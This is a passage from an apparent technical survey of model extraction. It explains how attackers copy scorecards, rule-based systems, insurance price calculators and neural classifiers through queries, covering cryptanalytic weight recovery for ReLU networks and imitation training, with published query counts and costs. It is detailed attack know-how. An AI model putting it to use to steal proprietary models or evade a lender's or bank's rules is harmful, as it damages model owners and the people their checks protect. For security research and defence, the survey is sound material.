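A scorecard gives points for each answer on a form, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. The New York police formula that Tan and colleagues recovered from records of stops was a scorecard with three items. The query counts below follow from the structure of such systems, not from experiments on real lenders or insurers.

Suppose a lender's scorecard has four age bands, five types of employment, three bands for time at the current address and four for existing loans, which makes 240 possible combinations. If the lender shows the total score, an attacker needs only 13 queries to work out the score for every combination: one for a starting applicant and one for each of the 12 other bands or types. If moving to the next age band raises the score from 310 to 335, that band is worth 25 more points than the one before, whatever the other answers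 are. An attacker who doesn't know the edges of the bands has to find them with threshold searches.

These queries reveal the differences in points between bands, but not the points printed on the lender's scorecard. Adding ten points to every age band and subtracting ten from every type of employment leaves every applicant's total unchanged, so the copy is still functionally equivalent even if its points differ from the lender's.

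If the lender shows only whether an application passes, the attacker learns about a feature's points only from applicants near the pass mark, and may never learn the exact values. Suppose two yes-or-no answers are worth 10 and 20 points and the pass mark is 30. An applicant needs both to pass, as they would if each answer were worth 15. For the lender with 240 possible applicants, the attacker can try them all. A scorecard with ten features of five bands each has nearly 9.8 million combinations, so the attacker would need the methods for linear classifiers that return only a class.

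Price calculators are easier to copy because they always show a number. Many insurance tariffs multiply a base price by a factor for each feature instead of adding points. Suppose a standard driver pays $400, a young driver $720 and a city driver $500. A young city driver should pay $900 if the calculator multiplies (400 × 1.8 × 1.25) or $820 if it adds (400 + 320 + 100). The attacker can find out which by getting a quote for a young city driver. If the price is neither, the calculator may have a special rule for that combination, or a minimum or maximum price.

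Special cases of this kind quickly increase the number of quotes an attacker needs. With 40 yes-or-no features that each have a separate effect, 41 quotes are enough. If every pair of features can also have its own effect, the attacker needs 821. A sample of 100 random quotes also has a 90% chance of missing a surcharge that applies to one customer in 1,000. Someone who wants only the prices, not the rules, can collect quotes in bulk, as the competitors whom Compulife sued had done, but will have prices only for the customers they asked about.

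### How rules differ from learned models

Hand-written thresholds are easier to find than learned ones, because people tend to choose round numbers. Suppose a bank holds transfers above $3,000 and the attacker searches between $0 and $10,000. After seven steps of binary search, the limit must be between $2,969 and $3,047. An attacker who guesses $3,000 can confirm it with two more queries, while continuing the search to the nearest dollar would take seven. A learned threshold might be $2,983.50, and guessing round numbers wouldn't find it.

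Exceptions are harder to find in rules than in many learned models. A logistic regression applies the same weights to every input, so an attacker who sees its scores for some inputs can work out how it will treat all others. A rule that holds payments to one account affects no other payments, so queries about other accounts don't reveal it. Learned trees can also contain narrow exceptions, but a training algorithm usually needs several similar records to create one, whereas a person can write a rule after a single incident.

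Rule systems also often have hidden state, so the answer depends on earlier events as well as the current input. If a bank holds the fourth transfer from an account within 24 hours, an attacker who sends the same transfer four times gets three approvals and one hold. L* can in principle handle this by treating each transfer as a character and the account's history as the text. But L* has to start every text from the beginning, so the attacker needs a fresh account or a day's wait for each test. Learned fraud detectors that use an account's history as a feature cause the same difficulty.

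Human review makes the answers slower and less consistent. If a rule only refers a payment to an analyst, the attacker sees the analyst's decision and not the rule's. Inconsistent answers are a serious problem for exact learning, because a single wrong one can make L* add a state that doesn't exist. If analysts depart from their usual practice at random in 10% of cases, an attacker who asks every question three times and takes the majority answer will still get about 28 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Such errors do less damage to a trained imitation, which only has to fit most of the answers. The web filter and antivirus experiments involved no human reviewers or account histories, so they don't show how much harder these obstacles make extraction.

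Rules can also change during an attack. At one query per second, the 433,177 queries for the filter with 135 states would take five days, whereas Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Answers collected before and after a change may not fit any single set of rules. But editing one rule usually leaves the others unchanged, while retraining a model can shift many of its answers slightly. An attacker who has recovered the old rules can therefore recheck them one at a time and replace only the ones that changed, although this won't reveal a new rule for cases that the checks don't cover.

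## Recovering the exact weights of a neural network

A copy can closely match a neural network's answers and still have quite different weights. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type, an attacker can sometimes calculate the original weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares this to breaking a block cipher, an encryption method that also works in layers. In both cases, the attacker knows the structure and works out the secret numbers inside it by choosing inputs and studying the outputs.

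### Flat pieces and creases

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, called the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the total. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. The final layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs.

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output is a weighted sum of the features, so its graph is flat. Where a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly. With two features, the graph looks like a folded sheet of paper, and each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron's total is zero.

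Suppose the target has a single hidden neuron and computes f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1). The attacker measures the slope in two places, using three queries for each.

| Query | Answer | Slope from the first point of the group |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | |
| (0.1, 0) | 5 | 0 along x₁ |
| (0, 0.1) | 5 | 0 along x₂ |
| (2, 0) | 14 | |
| (2.1, 0) | 14.6 | 6 along x₁ |
| (2, 0.1) | 13.7 | −3 along x₂ |

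Between the two places, the slope changes by (6, −3). This is the neuron's weights, (2, −1), multiplied by its output weight of 3. The attacker can't separate the two factors, but can divide −3 by 6 to find that the second weight is −0.5 times the first.

To find the crease, the attacker extends the two flat pieces until they meet. Where x₂ = 0, one piece has height 5 and the other has height 6x₁ + 2, so they meet at x₁ = 0.5. The neuron's total is zero there, so if the first weight is 1, the bias must be −0.5. The resulting copy, 5 + 6·max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5), matches the target on every input.

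The sign was easy to find here because the graph is level wherever the only neuron is off. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides of the crease. A neuron with weights (2, −1) that switches on changes the slope by the same amount as one with weights (−2, 1) that switches off. A crease therefore determines a neuron's weights only up to scale and sign.

### What "exact" means

The copy above is a rescaled version of the target, and no query can distinguish the two, as Jagielski and colleagues explained. Nor can a query detect that neurons have been reordered. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) add in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that an attacker may merge two neurons with identical weights and biases, or drop one whose output the next layer does not use. These changes are called symmetries, and even an "exact" copy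 may differ from the target by them. Reversing a neuron's sign is not a symmetry, because the neuron would then be active where it should be inactive.

Real computers also round their calculations, so papers on exact recovery report how far the copy's weights or answers are from the target's.

### One layer at a time

The attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovers a deep network layer by layer:

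1. Find creases by measuring slopes along random lines. If the slope differs between two points, at least one crease lies between them, and binary search can locate it.
2. At each crease, compare the slopes just on either side of it to get the neuron's weight ratios.
3. Keep the ratios that belong to the layer under attack.
4. Settle each neuron's sign.
5. Use the recovered weights to calculate the layer's outputs, treat these as the inputs to the next layer, and repeat.

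Within one flat piece, the network computes g·x + c, where g is the list of slopes. Crossing the crease of a first-layer neuron with weights w changes g by a·w, where a is the neuron's combined effect on the output through all later layers. The value of a depends on where the crossing happens, but the ratios between the weights in w stay the same.

This also helps with step 3. A first-layer neuron's crease is straight across the whole input space, so every point on it gives the same ratios. A later neuron's crease bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's crease, so different points on it usually give different ratios. The attacker keeps the ratios that turn up repeatedly.

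The attacker can't directly control the inputs to deeper layers. Suppose the layers recovered so far turn an input x into Gx + k within the current flat piece, where the attacker knows the matrix G. Crossing the crease of a neuron in the next layer then changes the slopes by a·Gᵀw, and the attacker solves for the neuron's weights w. If a neuron in the previous layer is off, it contributes nothing to this change, so the attacker can't recover the weight connected to it.

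Other points on the same crease can supply the missing entries. If one point gives (2, 4, ?, 6) and another gives (1, 2, 5, ?), the shared entries differ by a factor of two, so the combined list is (2, 4, 10, 6). If the shared entries were not proportional, the points would belong to different neurons.

To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at an input where the neuron switches between off and on, then moves the neuron's weighted sum slightly up and down while holding the rest of the layer still. The output changes only on the side where the neuron is on. The attacker has this much control over few layers beyond the first. For the others, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tried every combination of signs. There are about a million combinations for a layer of 20 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for a layer of 256.

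### Results with scores

The method grew out of work on shallow networks. Milli and colleagues (2019) showed how to recover a network with one hidden layer if the service returns the slopes directly. Jagielski and colleagues then estimated the slopes from ordinary outputs. Rolnick and Kording (2020) extended the theory to deep networks, but in practice their program recovered only the first two layers.

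Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compared their attack with Rolnick and Kording's earlier method on small networks with ten inputs. With two hidden layers of ten neurons each, the new attack needed about 66,000 queries instead of 4.2 million. With 20 neurons per layer, it needed about 140,000, while the earlier method failed in all ten attempts.

Their largest target was a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output differed from the target's by at most about 0.00000004. The deepest network they recovered had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

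Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search through sign combinations with methods whose running time grows polynomially with the network's size instead of exponentially. Their main technique, the neuron wiggle, changes the input so that one neuron's total moves a lot and the others in its layer move only a little. The large change passes through to the output if the neuron is on, but the ReLU blocks it if the neuron is off. Smaller changes in other neurons can hide the difference, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 points on the neuron's crease and takes the majority result.

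They tested this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1,249,802 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The wiggle gave the right sign for 2,038 of the 2,048 neurons, and all ten errors were among the results marked as uncertain. With faster methods for the first two layers and the last, recovering the signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer. However, they recovered only the signs and assumed the weight ratios were already known.

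Foerster and co-workers (2024) ran both stages and found that recovering the ratios, not the signs, was the main obstacle. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack got no further than the third layer of an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours on the fourth layer, it had found six of the 16 neurons, despite starting with perfect copies of the earlier layers.

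### Why deeper layers fail

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two problems. The first is a shortage of independent equations. If only two neurons are on in the first layer and three are on in the second, the three outputs depend on two varying numbers. A point on a third-layer crease then gives two independent equations for three unknown weights. In the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of crease points gave enough equations. Liu and colleagues could use at least 90% of the points by combining incomplete solutions from pairs of them.

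The other problem is that creases from deeper layers can be mistaken for creases from the layer under attack. If the same intermediate neurons are active at two points on a deeper crease, the layers in between act as one fixed linear step, and both points give the same false ratios. Liu and colleagues test for this by extending each supposed crease and checking whether it bends where no recovered neuron could bend it. This is less of a problem in wide networks, because two points seldom have exactly the same active neurons.

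With these corrections, they ran the full attack on two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. It took under two hours and about 300 million queries on the network trained on MNIST, and about 20 hours and 930 million queries on the one trained on CIFAR-10. On an MNIST network with layers twice as wide, rounding errors built up and the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

The percentage of weights recovered overstates how closely these copies match their targets. For the narrower MNIST network, the attack found 99.68% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing ones affected about a quarter of the input space. The first layer, which is the easiest to recover, holds 6,272 of that network's 6,728 weights, so even a poor result in the deeper layers barely lowers the percentage. Liu and colleagues also let each input range from about −1,000 to 1,000, far beyond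 ordinary pixel values, so their figures don't measure how well the copies agree with the targets on real images.

This method cannot recover some of the missing weights, however many queries the attacker makes. If an earlier neuron is off everywhere along a later neuron's crease, no point on the crease reveals the weight between them, although both neurons may be on for other inputs.

### Recovery from labels alone

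An attacker can't see the slopes if a service returns only a class, but a ReLU network's decision boundary is also made of flat pieces, and it usually bends where it crosses a crease. With two features, the boundary is a line with corners. Each corner lies on a crease, and two corners on the same straight crease determine its position. With d features, each bend reveals a (d − 2)-dimensional slice of a crease, and two slices of the same first-layer crease are usually enough to determine it.

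*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) used points on the decision boundary to recover weights, but still had to guess the signs. The networks it recovered had at most four hidden neurons and two classes.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) found a polynomial-time way to determine the signs. The attacker starts at a bend in the decision boundary and follows the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches on or off, which bends the boundary again. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the target neuron is on, because the neuron then passes changes to later layers. The difference is small, so the attacker may need up to about 1,000 bends per neuron.

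They report extracting a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters, but they gave the attacker a great deal of help in the experiment. They assumed perfect copies of all earlier layers at every stage and calculated the boundary's slopes from the target's weights. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which would have been weeks without a better algorithm.

The first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks came two years later, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). It determines the signs from bends the attacker has already collected. On the side where a neuron is on, its weights help determine the boundary's direction, so the match between that direction and the weights varies more from bend to bend than on the other side. With 50 bends per neuron and no measurement error, this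 method recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly in a network with layers of 128 neurons, compared with 337 for following the boundary.

Ito and colleagues then attacked four networks with layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or on similar pictures of clothing. They recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. The copies matched their targets on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs, but the paper gives no figure for real pictures.

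The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each with six. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the larger attack, on a network with 14,090 parameters, would cost about $53 million. At 1,000 queries per second, it would take more than three years.

### The largest networks recovered

The largest networks in this literature are not the largest ones that anyone has fully recovered.

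| Attack | Answers used | Hidden layers | Parameters | What the experiment recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 1 of 128 | 100,480 | The whole network |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Scores | 8 of 256 | 1,249,802 | Signs only |
| Liu and colleagues | Scores | 8 of 8 | About 25,000 | 99.9% of the weights that matter |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | Labels | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | Separate layers, using the target's weights |
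| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 of 16 | 14,090 | All but the nearly inactive neurons |

All five networks had been trained on real image data. The largest network recovered completely through queries alone appears to be the MNIST network from 2020, which had only one hidden layer. Later attacks have mainly handled deeper networks and removed the need for scores.

### Distance from deployed classifiers

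These attacks assume a fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Such networks are weak image classifiers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues studied one that classified 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while a transformer they cite reached 99.5%.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, are the easiest step towards realistic targets. A convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect their attack to work on it unchanged. Several papers from 2026 deal with convolutional networks directly, including *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, which drops the usual assumption that the attacker knows the network's layout.

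The weights of transformers are harder to recover because attention layers multiply quantities computed from the input by one another, which makes the output curved instead of flat between creases. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers one component found in many transformers, but only in isolation, and a customer who queries a whole transformer can't feed inputs straight into that component.

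Other activation functions, the rules that neurons apply to their totals, can make recovery harder or easier. A sigmoid rises smoothly from zero to one, so it leaves no creases. A leaky ReLU still has a crease but lets a fraction of each negative total through, so a neuron never completely hides the ones before it. The attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a leaky ReLU network and none in the ReLU version. It had access to the target's parameters and internal values, so the result compares the two functions but doesn't show what an outsider could do.

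Rounded scores are also a serious obstacle, because the attacks that use scores assume 64-bit precision. If a service rounds its scores to four decimal places, the difference between two scores can be off by 0.0001, so a slope measured over a step of 0.001 can be off by 0.1. Longer steps reduce the error but may cross another crease. Small errors also grow with depth. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second and could prevent recovery of the third, unless they refined the weights along the way.

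Finally, the attacker needs to be able to submit inputs with arbitrarily precise values. An image service typically accepts only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, and may resize or compress the picture before the network processes it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change to a pixel is then about 0.004, which is too coarse to place an input exactly on a crease. This also hinders label-only attacks, which have to locate the decision boundary very precisely to measure which way it faces.

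## Training an imitation of a neural classifier

An attacker who can't recover a network's exact weights can still train another network on the original's answers. The copy won't match the target on every input, but this method doesn't require unusually precise scores or knowledge of how the target is built. It also works on much larger models than exact recovery does. Jagielski and colleagues used it on an image classifier with 193 million parameters.

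### From answers to a copy

The attack has four steps, the last of which is optional:

1. Collect inputs, such as photographs.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Train a network to give the same answers.
4. Use this copy to choose more inputs, and repeat.

The attacker usually starts with a pretrained network. Anyone can download networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks already detect edges, textures and shapes, so the attacker only has to adapt one to the target's task.

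Suppose the target gives a picture scores of 70% for cat, 25% for dog and 5% for fox, and the untrained copy gives 50%, 30% and 20%. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −(y₁ ln p₁ + y₂ ln p₂ + y₃ ln p₃), where the y values are the target's scores and the p values are the copy's. The loss here is 0.87, and it falls to its minimum of 0.75 when the copy's scores equal the target's. If the target returns only the label "cat", y is 1 for cat and 0 for the others. Training then pushes the copy towards 100% cat, because the attacker doesn't see that the target gave dog a score of 25%.

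Scores matter most when the inputs have little to do with the target's task. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues sent general photographs to five specialised classifiers and trained copies on either all the scores or the label alone. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy was 54.8% with scores and 18.0% with labels. For a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, it was 92.4% with scores and 91.6% with labels. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a single label omits more information when there are 200 classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 71.1% to 53.6% for the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has only ten classes.

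An attacker may not need every score. Jagielski and colleagues found that the five highest of 1,000 scores were about as useful as all of them. The pictures they used suited the target's task, so the other 995 scores were probably close to zero.

### Choosing which inputs to send

Active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, can reduce the number of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has one feature and one threshold. Finding the threshold with an error rate of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels with randomly drawn examples, but about log₂(1/ε) with binary search. For an error rate of 0.1%, that is roughly 1,000 labels compared with ten.

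Some learners select from a supply of real examples, while others can invent any input. Model extraction can be placed in the second group because a prediction service returns a prediction for any input. But for image classifiers, most invented inputs are random coloured pixels, so attackers often collect real pictures and use the copy they are training to choose which ones to submit.

ActiveThief, an attack that Pal and co-workers published in 2020, finds pictures that the copy would classify differently after a very small alteration. These are the pictures whose classification is least certain. ActiveThief then picks a varied subset of them, so that the attacker doesn't pay for nearly identical answers.

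In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested a version of this method on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using artificial pictures. With 10,000 queries, it raised fidelity by three to five percentage points over random selection. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, the effect ranged from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. They suggest that a copy trained on very few answers can't yet be used to identify useful pictures.

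### Where the inputs come from

In 2017, Papernot and co-workers published an attack that needs only a small set of suitable pictures. The attacker trains a rough copy of the target on the target's answers to these pictures, calculates which small changes to each picture would most affect the copy's decision, and sends the altered pictures to the target. Training on the new answers corrects the copy near its decision boundary. If each round adds one altered version of every picture in the set so far, 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

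The altered pictures still closely resemble the originals, so they add little variety. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), such attacks succeed only on small data sets. Papernot and co-workers built the copy to make inputs that mislead the target, and *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copies made for this purpose classify much less accurately than those from other attacks. Li, Yi and Zhang combined altered pictures with active learning in 2018. Their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 77.5% fidelity with 1,600 queries and 84.1% with 25,600.

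In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) assumed an attacker who doesn't know the target's training data, its design or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the target varied photographs from public collections and trains a copy on the scores it returns. The photographs can be unrelated to the target's task, because a bird classifier's scores for a teapot still depend on the colours and shapes it uses to tell birds apart. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that an attacker could make a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

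Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet pictures and full scores.

| Target's task | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% |

These figures come from different runs than the comparison of scores and labels. In that comparison, the copies of most of the same targets were less accurate.

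The photographs were sometimes related to the task. ImageNet includes 42% of the object classes, though only 1% of the bird species. The photographs also need to be varied. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the other four targets instead, the copies' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even with ImageNet, some classes came up too rarely. The CIFAR-10 target seldom predicted "horse", and the copy recognised only 79% of horses, compared with the target's 96%.

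Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker all the pictures the owner had used to train the target, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.75% accuracy, but not the labels. The attacker sent only a few of the pictures to the target and used the rest for semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together. The method, MixMatch, uses the copy's own predictions as labels for the remaining pictures and trains the copy on those as well.

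| Queries | Fidelity, queried pictures only | Fidelity, with MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 did without it. On photographs of house numbers, 250 queries gave 96.4% fidelity.

**Generated pictures.** In two attacks from 2021, Data-Free Model Extraction and MAZE, the attacker has no pictures and trains a second network, called a generator, to produce them. The attacker usually trains the generator to produce pictures on which the copy and the target disagree, while training the copy to remove the disagreement.

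Such attacks use millions of queries, partly because the generator has to learn what a useful picture looks like. Its early pictures are little better than noise, and the answers to them reveal little about how the target classifies real photographs. The attacker also needs to know how changing a picture would change the target's scores. Without the target's weights, the attacker can't calculate this directly and has to send altered pictures and compare the answers. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so testing each of them separately would take 3,072 extra queries per picture. Testing a few random combinations gives a rough estimate, but even one extra query per picture doubles the number of queries.

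The table compares the four sources on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber collected the figures for altered and generated pictures from the original papers. The prices are based on Google's 2016 minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

| Inputs | Attack | Queries | Price | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures, altered | Li, Yi and Zhang | 25,600 | $13 | Over 91% | Not given | 84.1% |
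| Unrelated photographs | Knockoff Nets, repeated | 100,000 | $50 | 94.6% | 88.2% | Not given |
| Target's training pictures | MixMatch | 250 | $0.13 | 95.75% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Generated | Data-Free Model Extraction | 20 million | $10,000 | 95.5% | 88.1% | Not given |
| Generated | MAZE | 30 million | $15,000 | 92.3% | 89.9% | Not given |

The last four copies are almost equally accurate, although their query counts differ by a factor of up to 120,000. An attacker who already has the right pictures needs very few queries, but one who has none must compensate with more queries.

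Later data-free attacks produced better copies. In 2023, Rosenthal and co-workers used 20 million queries to copy a target with 95.5% accuracy, and their copy reached 94.0%. When the target returned only labels, the copy reached 87.9% with 8 million queries.

### What the queries add

A copy's fidelity doesn't show how much the attacker gained from querying the target, because two networks that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of inputs even if they were trained independently. To measure the gain, a researcher has to train a baseline network on the same inputs, from the same starting weights, without the target's answers. The gain is the copy's fidelity minus the baseline's.

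Jagielski and colleagues made this comparison for the 193-million-parameter target, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had ImageNet's pictures. The baseline learned from ImageNet's own labels, and the copy from the target's scores. The figures below are for the larger of the two networks the researchers trained. An answer counts as right if the correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

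| Pictures with labels or answers | Baseline's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Baseline's fidelity | Copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 83.5% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| 130,000, plus the rest unlabelled | 85.1% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| 1.3 million | 93.7% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 96.2% |

The attacker could have reached 95.1% fidelity without any queries, and the 1.3 million queries raised this to 96.2%, closing only about a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%. In the second row, the networks were also trained to tell which way up the unlabelled pictures were, a task that needs no labels. This improved the baseline's accuracy by 1.6 points, more than the 1.3 points that the target's outputs added in the first row.

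Those small gains still matter. Jagielski and colleagues point out that image-recognition research was improving accuracy on ImageNet by only about one point a year. The baseline also depended on more than a million labels that other people had already produced. For an attacker with unlabelled pictures and no public labels, the target's answers replace all that labelling work, so the gain is much larger than the table shows.

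The baseline should therefore match what the attacker could realistically do instead. With MixMatch, the alternative to 250 queries is to label 250 pictures by hand. At 15 seconds each, that takes about an hour, and telling horses from trucks requires no expertise. If the pictures were retina scans, the attacker would need an eye specialist to label them, and the target's answers would be worth far more.

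### Pretraining, design and data

A copy can be more accurate than its target. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier that was 91.8% accurate, using 45,000 label-only queries and a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. Their copy was 96.3% accurate. The extra 4.5 points must have come from the larger network and its pretraining, because the copy can't have gained them by reproducing the target's answers.

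Pretraining matters most when the attacker has few queries. Against a target with 93.6% accuracy, a small network trained from scratch reached 51.0% fidelity with 1,000 queries, while a larger pretrained network reached 82.5%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 91.4% and 93.4%. The two networks also differed in design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

The attack's success also depends on how the owner trained the target. Atli and colleagues found that Knockoff Nets worked well on a pretrained traffic-sign classifier, where the copy reached 94.8% accuracy and the target 98.1%. Against a five-layer network trained from scratch, which had 91.5% accuracy, the copy reached only 54.5%. Similarly, on CIFAR-10 the copy reached 88.2% against the pretrained target and 61.4% against a nine-layer one.

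Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber successfully copied models trained from scratch by sending pictures that suited the task, so training from scratch does not guarantee protection. ImageNet pictures probably work less well against such models because a network trained only on traffic signs responds more or less arbitrarily to a photograph of a dog, whereas two networks pretrained on ImageNet respond to ImageNet pictures in similar ways. Pictures of traffic signs would avoid this problem.

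The copy doesn't need the same design as the target. In experiments by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, an 18-layer network often made a better copy than a 34-layer one when there were few queries, even if the target had 34 layers. With 45,000 queries, the deeper network was usually slightly better. They recommend choosing a design that suits the amount and variety of the attacker's data instead of matching the target.

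The choice of pictures made a large difference to fidelity. The following fidelity figures are for 18-layer copies of a 34-layer target trained from scratch, using labels alone. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied pictures. Stable Diffusion is a public image generator.

| Pictures sent | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries | Attacker's own estimate at 45,000 |
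|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% | About the same |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.6% | 77.9% |
| Stable Diffusion | 66.3% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 92.9% |

Training on a thousand pictures from the target's own data set produced a more faithful copy than training on 45,000 generated ones. The last column shows the fidelity an attacker would measure on spare pictures from the same source as the training pictures. The generated pictures were too easy, so an attacker who tested the copy on them would greatly overestimate its fidelity, while an attacker who used CINIC-10 would underestimate it.

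### Learning the target's mistakes

An attacker who plans to evade the target wants a copy that makes the same mistakes, but imitation training reproduces them poorly. In one experiment by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, the target misclassified 639 of 10,000 test pictures. The copy gave the same answer as the target on 98.4% of the pictures the target got right, but on only 21.1% of those it got wrong, or about 135 pictures. Its overall fidelity was still 93.5%. Some of the 135 shared mistakes may not result from copying, since any classifier may confuse a blurred cat with a dog.

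When both networks started from ImageNet weights, the copy shared 51.4% of the target's mistakes. This could mean the copy had learned more from the target, or that two networks with similar pretraining tend to make similar mistakes. A baseline trained on the correct labels would help separate these explanations.

A copy's fidelity to its target can exceed the target's accuracy, although Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber conclude that accuracy limits fidelity. One of their own copies agreed with its target on 91.95% of pictures, while the target was right on 91.76%. Jagielski and colleagues measured 93.4% fidelity on pictures of clothing, where accuracy was about 90%.

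Those copies differed from the target in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Giving a copy the same starting weights and order as the target raised fidelity only to 93.7%, because small variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations were enough to make the trained networks differ.

### Medical, tabular and text classifiers

Most of this research concerns everyday photographs, but the same methods work on other data. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied classifiers for US census records, medical images and financial news. They used Knockoff Nets and a simpler attack that trains on the target's scores. The copies' fidelity was about 96% for pneumonia in chest X-rays, 92% to 94% for the sentiment of financial news, and 81% for breast ultrasound.

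They then tested whether equally faithful copies could give different answers in individual cases. They made variants of each census and medical copy by randomly switching off units at ten rates from 1% to 10%, with 5,000 variants at each rate. Fidelity for the pneumonia classifier stayed close to 96%, but for 30% to 74% of the X-rays, depending on the attack and the rate, at least one of the 5,000 variants gave a different answer from the unaltered copy.

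That range exaggerates the problem, because an X-ray counts if even one of the 5,000 variants disagrees with the copy. If every variant independently changed 1% of its answers at random, practically all X-rays would count. No single variant disagreed with the copy on more than 4.4% of the X-rays, which is a better guide. For a classifier that predicted income from census records, the corresponding figure was 8% to 10%, even with at most 3% of the units switched off.

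For income and employment, the variants also differed in how equally they treated Black and white people. A copy of a lending model could therefore match the original's decisions overall and still treat one group worse than the original does. However, the variants all came from disabling parts of one copy, so the experiment doesn't measure how much separately trained copies would differ.

### Graph networks and recommenders

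In their review of model-stealing research, Oliynyk and colleagues found attacks on graph neural networks, recommender systems and autonomous driving, but they considered the work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions.

Graph neural networks classify items partly by their connections. A bank might use one to detect fraudulent accounts from each account's own transactions and those of the accounts it pays. An attacker who wants to train a copy needs to know the connections as well as each account's features, and may be unable to vary one input at a time because changing one account can affect the predictions for its neighbours.

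A recommender takes a customer's history and returns a ranked list of products. An attacker can query it by creating customers with invented histories. Even without scores, a ranking reveals more than a single class does. A list of the top ten products out of 1,000 gives 45 comparisons among those ten and 9,900 between them and the other 990. But many of these comparisons will be the same for every customer, because popular products tend to rank highly whatever the history. A list of bestsellers is therefore a useful baseline for judging a copied recommender.

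### Why published attacks are hard to compare

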